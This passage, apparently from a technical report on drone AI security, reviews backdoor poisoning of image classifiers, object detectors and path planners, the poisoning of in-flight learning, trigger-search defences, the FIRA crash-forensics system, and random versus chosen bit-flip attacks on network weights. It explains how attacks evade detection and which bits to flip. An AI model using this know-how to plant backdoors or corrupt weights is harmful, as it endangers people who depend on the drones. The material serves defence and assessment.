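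A trigger can therefore still work when distance and angle change, if the training images included such changes. A developer may unintentionally make the trigger more robust. Ahmari and colleagues rotated, flipped and recoloured their images to make the classifier more robust, a common practice that would also alter any trigger already in the images.

The mug results are limited because Liu and colleagues pasted the mug into existing photographs instead of placing it in front of a camera. They also assumed that the attacker controls the entire training process, and they poisoned 30 to 70 percent of the data, depending on the goal.

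Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, did test on photographs of real objects. To make detectors overlook traffic signs, they trained four types of detector on sign images with a blue square added by computer, then tested them on photographs of signs that had a real blue square on them. The attack's success rate was 93 to 98 percent on the edited images and 60 to 85 percent on the photographs.

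Achieving these figures also requires control over training, because the attack adds a penalty to the loss whenever the detector confidently recognises a marked sign. Dunnett and colleagues also tested two older attacks that change only the training data, and their own variant of one of them. All three did worse on the photographs, with success rates from below 1 percent to about 70 percent depending on the attack and the detector. Raising the poisoning rate either failed to help or damaged the detector's normal performance. They conclude that data poisoning alone is an unreliable way to put a backdoor into an object detector. A company that trains the model for the drone's maker is therefore much better placed to insert a backdoor than someone who can only secretly add images to a dataset.

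They also found that the usual success rate can mislead. When used to make one detector mistake a sign for a different one, an older attack produced the false category for 94 percent of the photographed signs. But the detector also reported the true category for 99 percent of them, as a second box on the same object. A drone's response to two contradictory boxes depends on its code. A landing-pad classifier with a single yes-or-no output can't produce this contradiction.

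The evidence is thinner for changes of light. *CIS-BA* (2025) reports tests on six real-world videos that varied lighting, viewing angle and distance. Its triggers rely on how objects in a scene relate to each other rather than on a printed pattern. The success rate was close to 100 percent in four videos and about 5 percent lower in the two with more extreme angles and longer distances. The test was small and used an unusual kind of trigger, so it doesn't show that a chessboard would work at dusk. Liu and colleagues expect faint patterns to fail under changing light or after printing, so they recommend clearly visible objects. A trigger that works outdoors may therefore be visible to people, in which case the best way to avoid suspicion is to use a harmless-looking object such as a mug.

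### Backdoors in path planners

Data poisoning also works on networks that plan whole routes. Xiong and Jagannathan attacked neural path planners, which take a map, a starting point and a goal and produce a path. They tested planners in which the network proposes the next point to explore and planners in which it estimates which points are worth searching first.

A false label is not enough here, because the attacker has to specify what a bad path looks like. Xiong and Jagannathan use three building blocks for this: reach a region, avoid it, or stay in it between two points in time. Each has a score that is positive when the path does what the attacker wants. For "stay in region P from step 7 to step 20" the score is

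φ = −max P(s_t), for t from 7 to 20

where P(s_t) is the robot's distance from the region's edge at step t, counted as negative inside the region. If the robot is always at least 0.3 metres inside, φ is at least 0.3. If it is 0.2 metres outside at its furthest, φ is −0.2. An attacker who controls training can subtract a multiple of φ from the loss for marked maps, so that training rewards the bad path. An attacker who can only contribute data computes bad paths in advance and submits them together with marked maps.

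When the second attacker poisoned 5 percent of the training data, a small mark on the map caused the planned misbehaviour in 94 to 98 percent of cases, on maps the network had not seen in training. The robot went to a wrong place, stayed trapped in an area, or wasted energy travelling back and forth. Without the mark, the poisoned planner's paths were at most about 3 percent longer on average than those of an unpoisoned planner. The landing-pad study does not include a comparison with an unpoisoned network.

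The larger datasets contained 95 million training paths, so the 5 percent amounts to 4.75 million. A program can generate that many, but somebody would have to accept a contribution of that size.

Xiong and Jagannathan also required the bad paths to avoid obstacles. A safety module that only rejects movements likely to cause a collision, like the one on the forest drone described earlier, would therefore let such a path through. A check could stop it only by using information about where the drone is supposed to go. The experiments used simulations and recorded images, some filmed from drones, but no physical robot.

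### Searching a finished model for a backdoor

A buyer who receives only the finished weights can't inspect the training data and doesn't know which trigger to test. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed a search for this situation. It measures how much images must be changed for the network to assign them all to a given category. In a network without a backdoor, the change is large. If a small patch is enough for one category, that category is suspicious.

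For each category, the search looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m that determines where the pattern covers the image:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

The method starts with a random pattern and mask and adjusts them step by step, much as training adjusts weights, while keeping the network's weights fixed. It minimises the error in getting the network to assign a set of clean images to the chosen category when the pattern is applied, plus a multiple of the mask's size. The result is approximately the smallest patch that makes the network choose that category.

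The method then compares the patch sizes. For example, if a classifier has seven categories and the patches measure 20, 88, 94, 97, 100, 104 and 109 pixels, the median is 97. The distances from it are 77, 9, 3, 0, 3, 7 and 12, and their median is 7. Multiplying this by 1.4826, a standard statistical correction, gives about 10.4. For the 20-pixel patch, the ratio of its distance to this value is 77/10.4 = 7.4. Wang and colleagues treat a patch as suspicious if it is smaller than the median and its ratio exceeds 2.

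This comparison can't work on the landing-pad network if it has only two categories. The median of two sizes lies halfway between them, so both are equally far from it, and the figure is always 1/1.4826, or 0.67. An assessor could still reconstruct the two patches, but would have to compare them with patches from unpoisoned networks trained for the same task. Ahmari and colleagues did not try such a search. Their abstract mentions a framework for identifying infected models, but the test they describe runs the network on images containing the trigger, so it only helps someone who already knows the trigger.

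The search also needs the network's weights and some clean images, and unsuitable settings can make it miss a backdoor. It looks for a conspicuously small patch, so it can miss a trigger that covers much of the image. According to Abbasi and colleagues, reconstruction works well on patches that an attacker can reuse on any image, but poorly when the trigger changes with each image. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2021) describe backdoors that make the network misclassify one or a few particular images without any added trigger, so the search has no trigger to find. A search of the delivered file also can't find a backdoor that enters later, for instance through learning in flight or flipped bits in memory, or one in a second network elsewhere in the program.

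Path planners are also difficult to search for triggers because they have no list of categories to go through. Xiong and Jagannathan adapted the search to look for a mark that maximises the score φ. The adapted search recovered the triggers clearly when they gave it the attacker's actual goal, and it found no clear pattern in unpoisoned planners. It failed when they gave it a wrong goal, and an assessor would normally have to guess the goal.

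Later work has adapted the approach to particular kinds of network, including object detectors. For these, Dunnett and colleagues name Django (2023) and ODSCAN (2024), which search for changes to individual objects instead of whole images. They also describe a 2025 method that examines images while the detector is in use. It varies the background behind an object and measures the detector's confidence, which stays unusually steady if the object carries a trigger. On a drone, this would take computing time for every image, and it would have to detect the trigger before the drone acts on the detector's output.

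Further training on clean data may not remove a backdoor. When Xiong and Jagannathan tried it, the trigger still worked in 85 to 92 percent of cases. They did not establish why, but the single neuron from the beginning of this section suggests a possible reason. Images without a chessboard never change w, so it stays at −6 however many of them the developer adds. Dunnett and colleagues retrained their detectors briefly with 50 or 100 clean images, and in most cases marked signs still disappeared more than 40 percent of the time. They knew of no repair method designed for object detectors that works on every type. A buyer who finds a backdoor is therefore safer rejecting the model and having a new one trained on data from a trusted source.

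## A drone that goes on learning in flight

Even a clean model from a trusted source may not stay clean if the drone changes its weights after take-off. Some drones use online learning, which means they keep updating the weights while in use, because they meet scenes that their training images didn't cover. Nobody on board can label the new images, so the drone's software labels them itself. After the first update, the weights differ from the ones people assessed on the ground, so a hash recorded before take-off no longer matches, whether or not the update was harmless.

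### Where the labels come from

*Training on the Fly* (Cereda, Giusti and Palossi, 2024) describes such a method for the tiny Crazyflie drone. The network estimates the position and orientation of a person in front of the camera, so it is not a classifier. The drone uses these estimates to stay at a fixed distance from the person. To adapt the network to a new place, the drone collects 512 images while it moves and the person stands still. Its software tracks roughly how far it has moved, and can therefore calculate how the person's relative position should have changed between two images. Training then penalises estimates that disagree with this calculation. For 32 of the images, the person stands in an agreed place, so their position is known.

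The method works only if the person behaves as agreed. When Cereda and colleagues left out the known positions and trained the network on the assumption that a moving person stood still, it gave the same output for every image. No one was attacking the network, but the result shows how much its weights depend on whoever controls the scene.

Huang and colleagues simulated online learning with MobileNetV2, a compact image classifier, on four missions: following a target, avoiding obstacles, recognising a location, and landing. For obstacle avoidance, a distance sensor supplied the labels. On the other missions, the network labelled new images with its own classifications. The drone collected images in batches of 32 and updated the network's weights after each full batch.

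### How a mark in the scene changes the weights

In Huang and colleagues' main example, a drone follows enemy tanks and keeps learning what they look like. The enemy puts the same mark on its tanks. The drone still recognises the tanks, labels their images "target" and trains on those images, so its network gradually learns to rely on the mark. When the enemy then removes the mark from a tank, the updated network fails to recognise the tank, and the drone hovers in place, where the enemy can shoot it down or capture it. The enemy never touches the drone's computers, and every label is correct while the marks are on.

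A single neuron shows how this could happen. Suppose x₁ measures how tank-like a shape is, x₂ is 1 if the mark is in view and 0 otherwise, and a positive result means "target". The table below compares the weights before the flight with weights that training might produce.

| Image | x₁, x₂ | Before: 4x₁ − 2.8 | After: x₁ + 2x₂ − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| marked tank | 1, 1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| bush | 0.4, 0 | −1.2 | −1.6 |
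| unmarked tank | 1, 0 | 1.2 | −1.0 |

If the flight shows only marked tanks and bushes, both sets of weights classify every image correctly. With equal numbers of each and the usual logistic loss, the second set has a slightly lower total loss, 0.50 against 0.53 per pair of images, so training does not favor the first set. When an unmarked tank appears, the software labels it "no target" and trains on that label, which reinforces the mistake.

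But the measurements don't match this story. After poisoning, the target-following network still classified 100 percent of ordinary test images correctly, and it gave the attacker's answer for 96 percent of images with the trigger. The network therefore had an ordinary backdoor triggered by the mark, and a drone using it would probably still have followed an unmarked tank.

The attack on obstacle avoidance is easier to reconcile with the results. The attacker puts marked objects below the flight path, where the camera sees them but the distance sensor measures a free path. The software labels these images "no obstacle", and the network learns to associate the mark with free space. The attacker can then put the mark on an object in the drone's way. The distance sensor would still detect that object, so a program that used the sensor for braking as well as labelling might prevent a collision.

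The effect of poisoning on the complete updated networks varied between missions:

| Mission | Accuracy on ordinary images, before and after poisoning | Attack success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Landing | 98.8%, 83.9% | 82.0% |
| Obstacle avoidance | 98.4%, 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Recognising a location | 99.1%, 75.0% | 56.3% |
| Target following | 100%, 100% | 95.9% |

Research on ordinary image classifiers supports the basic finding but makes different assumptions about the attacker. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, gave clean models backdoor-like behaviour purely through updates during use. About 90 percent of inputs with the trigger received the attacker's answer, and predictions for other inputs stayed close to normal. The attacker needed the original weights but not the update method. However, the attack relies on small,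 precisely calculated pixel changes to images sent to a shared service, and these changes would be hard to reproduce with objects in front of a drone's camera.

Su, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, argue that earlier studies exaggerated the danger by letting the attacker see the current weights or other users' images. Without such access, the adapting models were more robust than previously believed. Their stronger attack trains a substitute model on the outputs that the real model returns to the attacker. An attacker on the ground receives no such outputs from a drone and can only watch how it moves.

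### Investigating a crash without the drone

Huang and colleagues at Georgia Tech presented FIRA at USENIX Security in August 2026. The system is for investigating crashes after which nobody can recover the drone, so investigators have only the data received by radio and the model as it was before take-off. FIRA prepares for such crashes before the flight, transmits selected data during it, and reconstructs the events afterwards.

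The preparation produces a causal graph, a map of which parts of the system can influence which others. Drone software consists of many modules that exchange messages through named channels. FIRA analyses the firmware's machine code, so it doesn't need the source code. It draws an arrow from each module to the channels that module writes to, and from each channel to the modules that read it.

The graph must also include the neural network, which has far too many neurons to represent individually. FIRA therefore groups neurons that belong to the same output channel of a layer and detect related visual features. It uses test images to measure how much each group contributes to each category, then keeps the most influential groups and links them from layer to layer. The combined graph contains the possible paths from the camera through the network to the motors.

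The radio link is too slow to carry all of this information. The long-range radios that Huang and colleagues consider carry 0.25 to 5 megabits per second, and messages from other modules use part of that capacity. In one layer of MobileNetV2, they count 960 neuron groups with 1,440 weights each. At 4 bytes per weight, a complete update of this layer takes 44 megabits. FIRA therefore sends only the most influential groups and prioritizes the deeper layers. Modules with many connections or quickly changing values also send messages more often.

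In the tank example, FIRA sent 70 neuron groups at 0.1 megabits per second. Those groups contain about 100,000 weights, which would take 32 seconds to send at 4 bytes each. The paper gives an average of 1.8 seconds and doesn't explain the difference. If the longer time is correct, the ground station could be missing the last half minute of learning before a crash.

After a crash, FIRA looks for the first abnormal motor command. It then traces the graph backwards from that command, using the times of received messages to find which module influenced which, and discards paths that carried no messages in the relevant period. In the tank example, the graph contained 413 modules, of which 131 were active in flight. The reconstructed path led from the camera through the target-following network to the position controller and the motors.

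This path shows that the network was involved, but not that it was at fault. FIRA therefore takes the ground station's copy of the model, replaces the selected groups with the last versions received before the crash, and searches the result for a backdoor with an existing scanner. Because the copy is only a partial reconstruction, it can't reliably reproduce the decision that caused the crash. With 70 groups replaced in the target-following network, the trigger worked on 11 percent of images, compared with 96 percent in the complete updated network, but the scanner still found the backdoor.

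### The 48 simulated crashes

Huang and colleagues tested FIRA on 48 simulated crashes, 12 for each of the four missions. They used three transmission rates, two versions of PX4 and two of ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot. FIRA correctly attributed 46 of the crashes, or 95.8 percent. Many of the cases are similar, because they consist of 16 combinations of mission and firmware, each tested at three rates, and involve only four different models.

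In one of the two failures, on a landing mission, FIRA found that the model was poisoned but missed the category that had caused the crash. In the other, on a target-following mission, the scanner found the poisoning with about 70 groups and with about 150, but not with about 100. Sending more data can therefore make the result worse. Huang and colleagues explain that the additional groups behaved normally and hid the signs of poisoning in the others.

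The landing missions also had a lenient standard for success. The classifier has ten categories, one of which means there is no landing pad. In some cases FIRA listed seven of the other nine as poisoned, and the result counted as correct because the responsible category was among them. Several categories may have been poisoned, but a random list of seven would include the responsible one 78 percent of the time.

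Huang and colleagues report that 5 percent of the neuron groups were enough to detect poisoning, but the 70 groups in the example are 7 percent of 960. Elsewhere the paper gives 50 groups for the same mission, which is about 5 percent. The landing missions used at least 140 groups, or 15 percent.

Poisoning caused all 48 crashes, so the results include correct attributions and misses but cannot show how often FIRA would wrongly blame poisoning. A program that blamed poisoning for every crash would have scored 100 percent. In a press release, Georgia Tech claims that FIRA distinguished cyberattacks from environmental or mechanical problems, but none of the 48 crashes had such a cause. The *USENIX Security ’26 Artifact Appendix* (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, 2026), which describes the published code and data, includes a comparison with a model that received clean updates. This comparison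 is a useful check on the reconstruction, but it does not test FIRA on a crash with another cause.

The missing false attribution rate strongly affects how many of FIRA's poisoning findings are correct. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 crashes result from poisoning, and that FIRA detects 48 of them. If it also wrongly attributed 10 percent of the other 950 crashes to poisoning, it would produce 95 false findings, and only about a third of its poisoning findings would be correct. With a false attribution rate of 1 percent, more than four fifths would be correct.

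A fair test would include crashes caused by wind, an empty battery or a broken motor, some of them on drones whose models were also poisoned. If a drone steers by a neural network, that network will usually appear somewhere in the path to the motors. Finding a backdoor in it doesn't establish that the trigger was in view when the drone crashed.

Besides malicious code on the drone, Huang and colleagues' threat model excludes altered log files, a compromised ground station, and jamming or manipulation of the radio link. An enemy who can put marks on tanks may well be able to jam a radio, and losing too many messages would break the reconstructed path. The tests covered only camera-based networks in simulation. FIRA chooses the important neuron groups before the flight, so it can miss groups that become important through learning.

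### Freezing, bounding and reverting the weights

The simplest protection is to freeze the weights before take-off. What the drone sees then can't change its weights, but the drone can no longer adapt. Cereda and colleagues compared frozen and adapted networks in an unfamiliar place where the drone had to stay in front of a walking person. A frozen network trained on about 2,600 real images failed immediately. One trained on 75,000 simulated images completed 91 percent of the path on average, and versions of it that had adapted without outside labels completed 92 to 100 percent. More varied training before the flight therefore provided most of the benefit in this test, although adaptation also reduced the position error by up to 26 percent. Each network made only three flights, so small differences mean little.

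A drone can also learn briefly and then freeze its weights. *On-device Self-supervised Learning of Visual Perception Tasks aboard Hardware-limited Nano-quadrotors* (2024) describes a drone that learns only during the first part of its mission, reducing its error by up to 30 percent. An attacker would have to control the scene during that phase, when an operator could be watching. The operator could also test the new weights before the mission continues. However, once its weights were frozen, the drone could not adapt to later changes in conditions, such as dusk.

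One way to bound the updates is to let only some of the weights change, though this gives up some of the improvement in accuracy. In an offline test by Cereda and colleagues, adapting all the weights without outside labels reduced the average error from 0.61 to 0.43. Adapting only the last layer, which holds 2.5 percent of the weights, reduced it to 0.47, more than three quarters of the full improvement. With correct labels the gap was wider, as adapting all the weights reduced the error to 0.27 and adapting only the last layer reduced it to 0.45.

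Restricting which weights can change doesn't limit how much harm those weights can do. On the trail drone, adding 3.43 to one bias in the last layer turned a correct command of +6° into −6°. Limiting the change in that bias to 0.5 would keep the command from falling below about +5°. But small changes can add up. In a neuron with 1,000 inputs of value 1, adding 0.005 to every weight shifts the result by 5. A useful limit therefore has to cover the combined effect on the output, and a tighter limit also leaves less room for useful learning.

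The software can also use a confidence threshold to exclude uncertain images from training. Su and colleagues found that this can make adapting models more robust, as can averaging the weights over time and randomly restoring some original weights. But a confidence threshold wouldn't stop the attack on the tank-following drone, because the images of the marked tanks are clear and the network recognises them with confidence.

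Reverting to the assessed weights removes whatever the drone has learned, good or bad. Researchers originally proposed this for accidental failures. *RDumb* (2023) describes itself as the first work to use resets against collapse, in which a continually adapting model ends up assigning nearly everything to a few categories. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, found that accuracy dropped sharply after each full reset and took time to recover. Their example is a reset every 1,000 updates. With 32 images per update and 30 images per second, that would be about every 18 minutes, which is longer than a Crazyflie can fly.

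Lim and colleagues instead reset the model only when its predictions become unusually concentrated, and they start with the layers nearest the output. Their measure is

C = Σ p ln p

where the p are the category probabilities computed from the batch's average raw outputs. With four equally likely categories, C is −1.39. If one category has 97 percent and the others have 1 percent each, C rises to −0.17. This can detect a collapse, but a backdoor that affects only marked images hardly changes C while no mark is in view. A drone that follows one tank for several minutes could also trigger resets for no good reason, because nearly all its images really do belong to one category.

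A drone can also keep a set of labelled test images on board and undo any update that lowers its accuracy on them. The check takes computing time, but it preserves useful learning as long as the old images remain a fair test. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, it could have caught the poisoned location model, whose accuracy fell from 99 to 75 percent. It would have missed the poisoned target-following model, which still classified every ordinary test image correctly.

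## Random bit errors in a drone's navigation network

Memory errors can also change the weights of a drone's navigation network without any learning. A charged particle, a dip in the supply voltage or a manufacturing defect can flip a stored bit. These errors occur at random, so experiments with them measure how well the network tolerates accidental faults and provide a baseline for judging what an attacker gains by choosing which bits to flip.

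### How far a drone flies with damaged weights

In *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems* (2021), Wan, Anwar and colleagues injected random bit errors into the network of a simulated drone. The drone flies indoors with one forward-facing camera, and for each image the network scores 25 fixed flight actions. Wan's team trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which the training program tries out actions and rewards the ones that keep the drone away from obstacles. Kim and Chen's indoor classifier also chose among flight commands, but it learned from a pilot's examples. Wan's drone has no destination and flies until it hits something. The average distance it flies before a collision is called the safe flight distance.

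The bit error rate, the share of stored bits that flip, determines how much damage the errors do. PULP-Dronet's weights contain about 2.6 million bits, so an error rate of 0.1 percent would flip about 2,600 of them.

In one experiment by Wan and colleagues, random bits flipped while the drone was still adapting the last two layers of its network to a new place. When the bits flipped late in the adaptation, the safe flight distance fell from 132 metres at the lowest error rate to 105 metres at the highest. When they flipped early, the distance fell only to 125 metres, because further training had time to repair the damage. Online learning can therefore help against accidental errors, even though it gave the enemy in the tank example a way to corrupt the weights.

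Some memory faults are permanent and hold a bit at 0 or at 1, whatever the program writes there. Training can only adapt the other weights to such a fault. Bits stuck at 0 reduced the safe flight distance to 116 metres, and bits stuck at 1 to 28 metres.

A network with frozen weights can't recover even from a momentary disturbance, because a flipped bit stays flipped until the program reloads the weights. The team tested trained networks in two simulated environments, with 100 repetitions per setting, and in both the drone flew less far as the error rate rose. In a simpler task, in which a program had to find its way across a grid with obstacles, an error that affected a single decision did almost no harm because later moves could make up for it, but an error that stayed in memory affected every move.

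### Which errors do the most harm

Errors in stored weights shortened flights more than brief errors in activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Wan and colleagues attribute this to convolution, in which a layer slides a small grid of weights across the image and computes the same weighted sum at every position. If there are 25 × 25 positions, each weight enters 625 sums per image, and one flipped bit distorts them all. A wrong activation affects only the sums that use it, and the next image overwrites it. Errors in the camera image did the least harm, because an image contains redundant information and each error lasts for only one frame. A permanent fault in the activation memory changes this ranking because it corrupts the results for every image. In the simulation, it made the task impossible.

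The network has three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The first two layers were the least sensitive to bit errors. Both end with two steps that can remove a wrong number: one replaces negative values with zero, and the other, max-pooling, keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. This explains their resistance only to errors that make a number too small, because a number that is far too large would pass through both steps. The third layer has no max-pooling and was more sensitive. The last layer was the most sensitive, because its outputs directly decide the action. According to the paper's diagram of the network, this layer has about 25,600 weights, a fortieth as many as the layer before it, so at the same error rate it receives far fewer bit flips, but they do more damage.

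The team also compared three 16-bit number formats, which split the bits differently between whole numbers and fractions. Without errors, the drone flew equally well with all three. With errors, the format with the narrowest range was the most robust, because its highest whole-number bit is worth 8, compared with 512 in the widest, so flipping that bit causes a much smaller error. In their conference slides, Wan and colleagues add that only the sign bit and the high-order whole-number bits are vulnerable.

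The values already in memory help explain why bits stuck at 1 are worse than bits stuck at 0. A bit stuck at its correct value does no harm. In the grid-task network, about 88 percent of the weight bits were 0, so a bit stuck at 1 is wrong about seven times as often as a bit stuck at 0. A bit stuck at 1 also tends to turn a small weight into a large one, which has more influence on the output. But this result depends on the weights. In the 8-bit format described earlier, the number −1 is all ones, and a sign bit stuck at 0 would turn it into 127. Bits stuck at 0 could therefore do serious harm to a network with many small negative weights.

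Newer robot models can also be sensitive to errors because they often contain normalisation steps, which rescale a layer's numbers according to their overall size. If four numbers are all 1 and an error turns one of them into 1,000, dividing by the new average of about 251 shrinks the three correct numbers to 0.004. *CREATE* (2026) injected random errors into the results of calculations in a robot's planner and its controller. The errors strongly skewed the normalised values in the planner but affected those in the controller only moderately.

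### Range checks and spare hardware

Large wrong values do the most harm, so a program can check for implausibly large weights. In *FRL-FI*, Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2022) record the smallest and largest weight in each layer after training and multiply both by 1.1. During flight, the program skips any calculation that uses a weight outside these limits. This has the same effect as setting the weight to zero, which is usually a good guess because most weights are close to zero.

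Suppose a layer's weights range from −0.5 to 0.5, so the check's limits are −0.55 and 0.55. In the narrowest of the three 16-bit formats, a flip in the highest whole-number bit turns a weight of 0.04 into 8.04. The check catches this, and skipping the weight leaves an error of 0.04 instead of 8. In simulated flights with damaged weights, the check increased the safe flight distance by a factor of 1.4 and added less than 2.7 percent to the running time.

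A range check can miss even a flip in the top bit, as in the earlier example of an 8-bit weight. This can happen in any model whose number format covers only the range of each layer's weights.

The usual alternative to the range check is redundancy. In triple modular redundancy, three copies of a component do the same work and the majority result is used. This can correct errors of any size, but the extra hardware adds weight and uses power, which slows the drone. Using a performance model rather than test flights, Wan and colleagues calculated that triple hardware reduced the distance a drone could safely fly, compared with the range check, by 9.3 percent for the standard drone in the AirSim simulator and by 87.8 percent for the DJI Spark, a small consumer drone.

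Keeping three copies of the weights requires much less hardware than carrying three processors. For PULP-Dronet, three copies would take up less than one megabyte. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) reduces the memory needed further by copying only the weights that contribute most to the network's output. Voting on stored weights doesn't correct errors in the calculations, and if an attacker makes the same change in two of the three copies, the vote selects the altered value.

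In FRL-FI, each of four drones trains in its own surroundings and sends its weights to a server, which averages them and sends the result back. If one drone's copy of a weight is wrong by 1, an equal average reduces the error to 0.25. An error on the server reaches all four drones in full, and server errors did more harm in the experiments. An attacker would therefore have reason to target the server rather than a single drone. To recover from server errors, the server regularly saves its weights and restores the saved version when the performance of more than half the drones drops sharply.

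### Training a network to tolerate errors

*BERRY* (Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues, 2023) accepts memory errors to save energy. Lowering a processor's voltage reduces its energy use but causes some memory cells to fail. Conventional computers need error rates below 10⁻¹⁵, according to *FRL-FI*, whereas the rate in low-voltage memory can exceed 1 percent. Error-correcting codes, which store extra bits to repair damaged data, may not be enough because several bits in the same memory word can fail.

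BERRY instead trains the network with errors. At each step, the program calculates one correction g from the intact weights and another, g̃, from a copy with randomly flipped bits. It then applies both to the intact weights θ:

θ_new = θ − α(g + g̃)

where α determines the size of the step. Part of the benefit probably comes from spreading information over more weights. If a signal depends on one weight of 1, losing that weight removes the signal. If ten weights of 0.1 carry it together, losing one costs only a tenth.

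The team tested BERRY on a simulated Crazyflie that had to reach a destination without hitting anything. The network's weights take up 1.1 megabytes, or 8.8 million bits. Each success rate is an average over 500 error patterns:

| Bit error rate | Approximate number of flipped weight bits | Success with ordinary training | Success with BERRY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| 0.01% | 880 | 84.0% | 88.6% |
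| 0.1% | 8,800 | 69.2% | 84.4% |
| 0.5% | 44,000 | 48.6% | 79.2% |
| 1% | 88,000 | 33% | 74.8% |

The rotors consume about 95 percent of the flight energy, so saving energy in the processor has only a small direct effect. But a cooler processor can use a lighter heatsink, and a lighter drone can fly faster. Wan and colleagues calculated that the best voltage, which caused an error rate of about 0.025 percent, would reduce the energy used per flight by 15.6 percent compared with normal voltage. At a lower voltage, with an error rate of 5.8 percent, the drone succeeded only 63 percent of the time and took such long detours that it used more energy than at normal voltage.

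Low-voltage errors recur at the same places on a given chip, so a network can learn to work around that chip's faults. On a simulated DJI Tello at a very low voltage, training in advance with random errors gave a success rate of 63.8 percent. A further 6,000 training steps on the faulty chip raised it to 84.8 percent. Each drone would then have its own weights, so an operator could no longer check the whole fleet against one reference hash.

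BERRY also held up against error patterns measured on two real test chips, but the flights were simulated. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) notes that error rates measured on reprogrammable chips don't translate directly to finished AI chips, because faults enter the two in different ways.

### Why an attacker's bit flips are different

A network that tolerates thousands of random bit errors may still fail when an attacker chooses a few. *FortiSky* (Wan, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) compared the two cases on simulated drones. Without errors, a single drone succeeded in 88.4 percent of its missions. The success rate fell to 80 percent at a voltage for which the error rate reported in BERRY is about 0.075 percent. If the network is as large as BERRY's, that rate corresponds to about 6,600 flipped weight bits. When an attacker with knowledge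 of the model chose the bits, 60 flips pushed the success rate below 10 percent.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, found a similar contrast on a real robot, though not a drone. The unaltered robot succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts, and in 16 of 20 after random flips, a difference well within chance. With 100 chosen flips, it failed all 20 attempts. The researchers emulated the flips, so the test measured the effect of the altered weights but not how easily an attacker could alter them in the robot's memory.

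Averages over random errors can hide a dangerous bit. If flipping one particular bit is enough to crash the drone, an error rate of 1 percent flips that bit in about 5 of 500 random patterns, which lowers the average success rate by at most one percentage point. If the crash requires two particular flips together, both occur in only one pattern in 10,000, so 500 patterns have about a 5 percent chance of including the combination. With five particular flips, the chance is practically zero. An attacker who knows the combination needs only one attempt. *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) likewise rejects random injection as a way to find harmful bits in driver-assistance networks, because errors can occur in too many places.

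Random errors also partly cancel out. If 100 flips each shift a score by 0.1, up or down with equal probability, the total shift is typically about 1, because it grows with the square root of the number of flips. An attacker can choose 100 flips that all shift the score in the same direction, for a total of 10. A network trained with BERRY to tolerate a shift of 1 may still fail at 10.

Tolerance of random errors helps against an attacker who can lower the processor's voltage but can't choose which bits fail. Wan and colleagues name this as a security benefit of low-voltage training, but warn that a model trained to withstand random errors may remain vulnerable to chosen ones, and vice versa. FortiSky therefore trains the model on the ground against chosen bit flips and on the drone's chip against low-voltage errors. The team reports success rates comparable to those of error-free missions,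 but assumes an attacker can flip only a limited number of bits, with at most one in each weight.

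## Chosen bit flips in stored weights

In the FortiSky simulations, 60 chosen bit flips did more harm than roughly 6,600 random ones. To do this on a real machine, an attacker has to identify the bits that matter and then flip only those in memory. Researchers can now identify them quickly and with little computation, but flipping them is harder, especially on a drone.

### How a search finds the harmful bits

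*Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019) described a search for bits to flip that later studies still use for comparison. The attack is white-box, meaning the attacker has full knowledge of the network's structure and weights. The attacker also needs a small sample of typical images, 256 in the main experiment. These don't need labels, because the search treats the unaltered network's predictions as correct.

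The search starts from each weight's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. The attacker uses these gradients to raise the loss instead of lowering it as training does.

Each bit in an 8-bit weight contributes a fixed amount, so an attacker can use the weight's gradient to estimate how much flipping each bit would change the loss. Suppose the stored number is 5 (00000101), each step in that number changes the weight by 0.0078, and the gradient is 2, so the loss rises twice as fast as the weight. Flipping the bit worth 64 raises the weight by 0.5 and should raise the loss by about 1. Flipping the top bit, worth −128, lowers the weight by 1 and should lower the loss by about 2. The attacker doesn't flip the top bit because that would help the network.

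Such estimates are accurate only for small changes, and flipping a high bit changes a weight a lot, so the program tests the best candidates. In each round, it picks the most promising bit in every layer, flips it, measures the loss on the sample images and flips it back. It then keeps the flip that caused the highest loss and starts the next round with the damaged network. The image classifier ResNet-18 has about 20 layers with weights, so 13 rounds take fewer than 300 trial flips.

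Flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million reduced an 8-bit ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 percent, which is what random guessing achieves with 1,000 image categories. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The larger ResNet-50 needed only 11 chosen flips, and AlexNet, an older design with 489 million bits, needed 17. These numbers are medians of five attempts.

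Early layers can be especially vulnerable. When Rakin and colleagues attacked only the first layer of a VGG16 network, 20 flips reduced its accuracy to about 10 percent, the level of guessing among ten categories. The same number of flips in the last layer left accuracy at 84.6 percent. In the drone network that Wan and colleagues exposed to random errors, the last layer was the most sensitive. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Rakin and colleagues' attack searches for flips whose errors get through the early layers, and later layers can amplify those errors. Rakin and colleagues also caution that the pattern may differ between designs, since the harmful bits in ResNets were spread fairly evenly across layers.

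### A search that needs no images

*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2026) showed that an attacker can often skip the search for which bits to flip. The basic method reverses the signs of the largest weights in the first ten layers. The attacker has to read and change the stored weights, but doesn't need to run the network or have any images.

A short calculation explains why large weights are good targets. After training, small changes to a weight hardly affect the loss, because training has already brought it close to a minimum. For a larger change Δw, the loss rises by about ½·h·(Δw)², where h measures how sharply the loss curves upwards. Reversing the sign of a weight w changes it by −2w, so the loss rises by about

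½·h·(−2w)² = 2·h·w²

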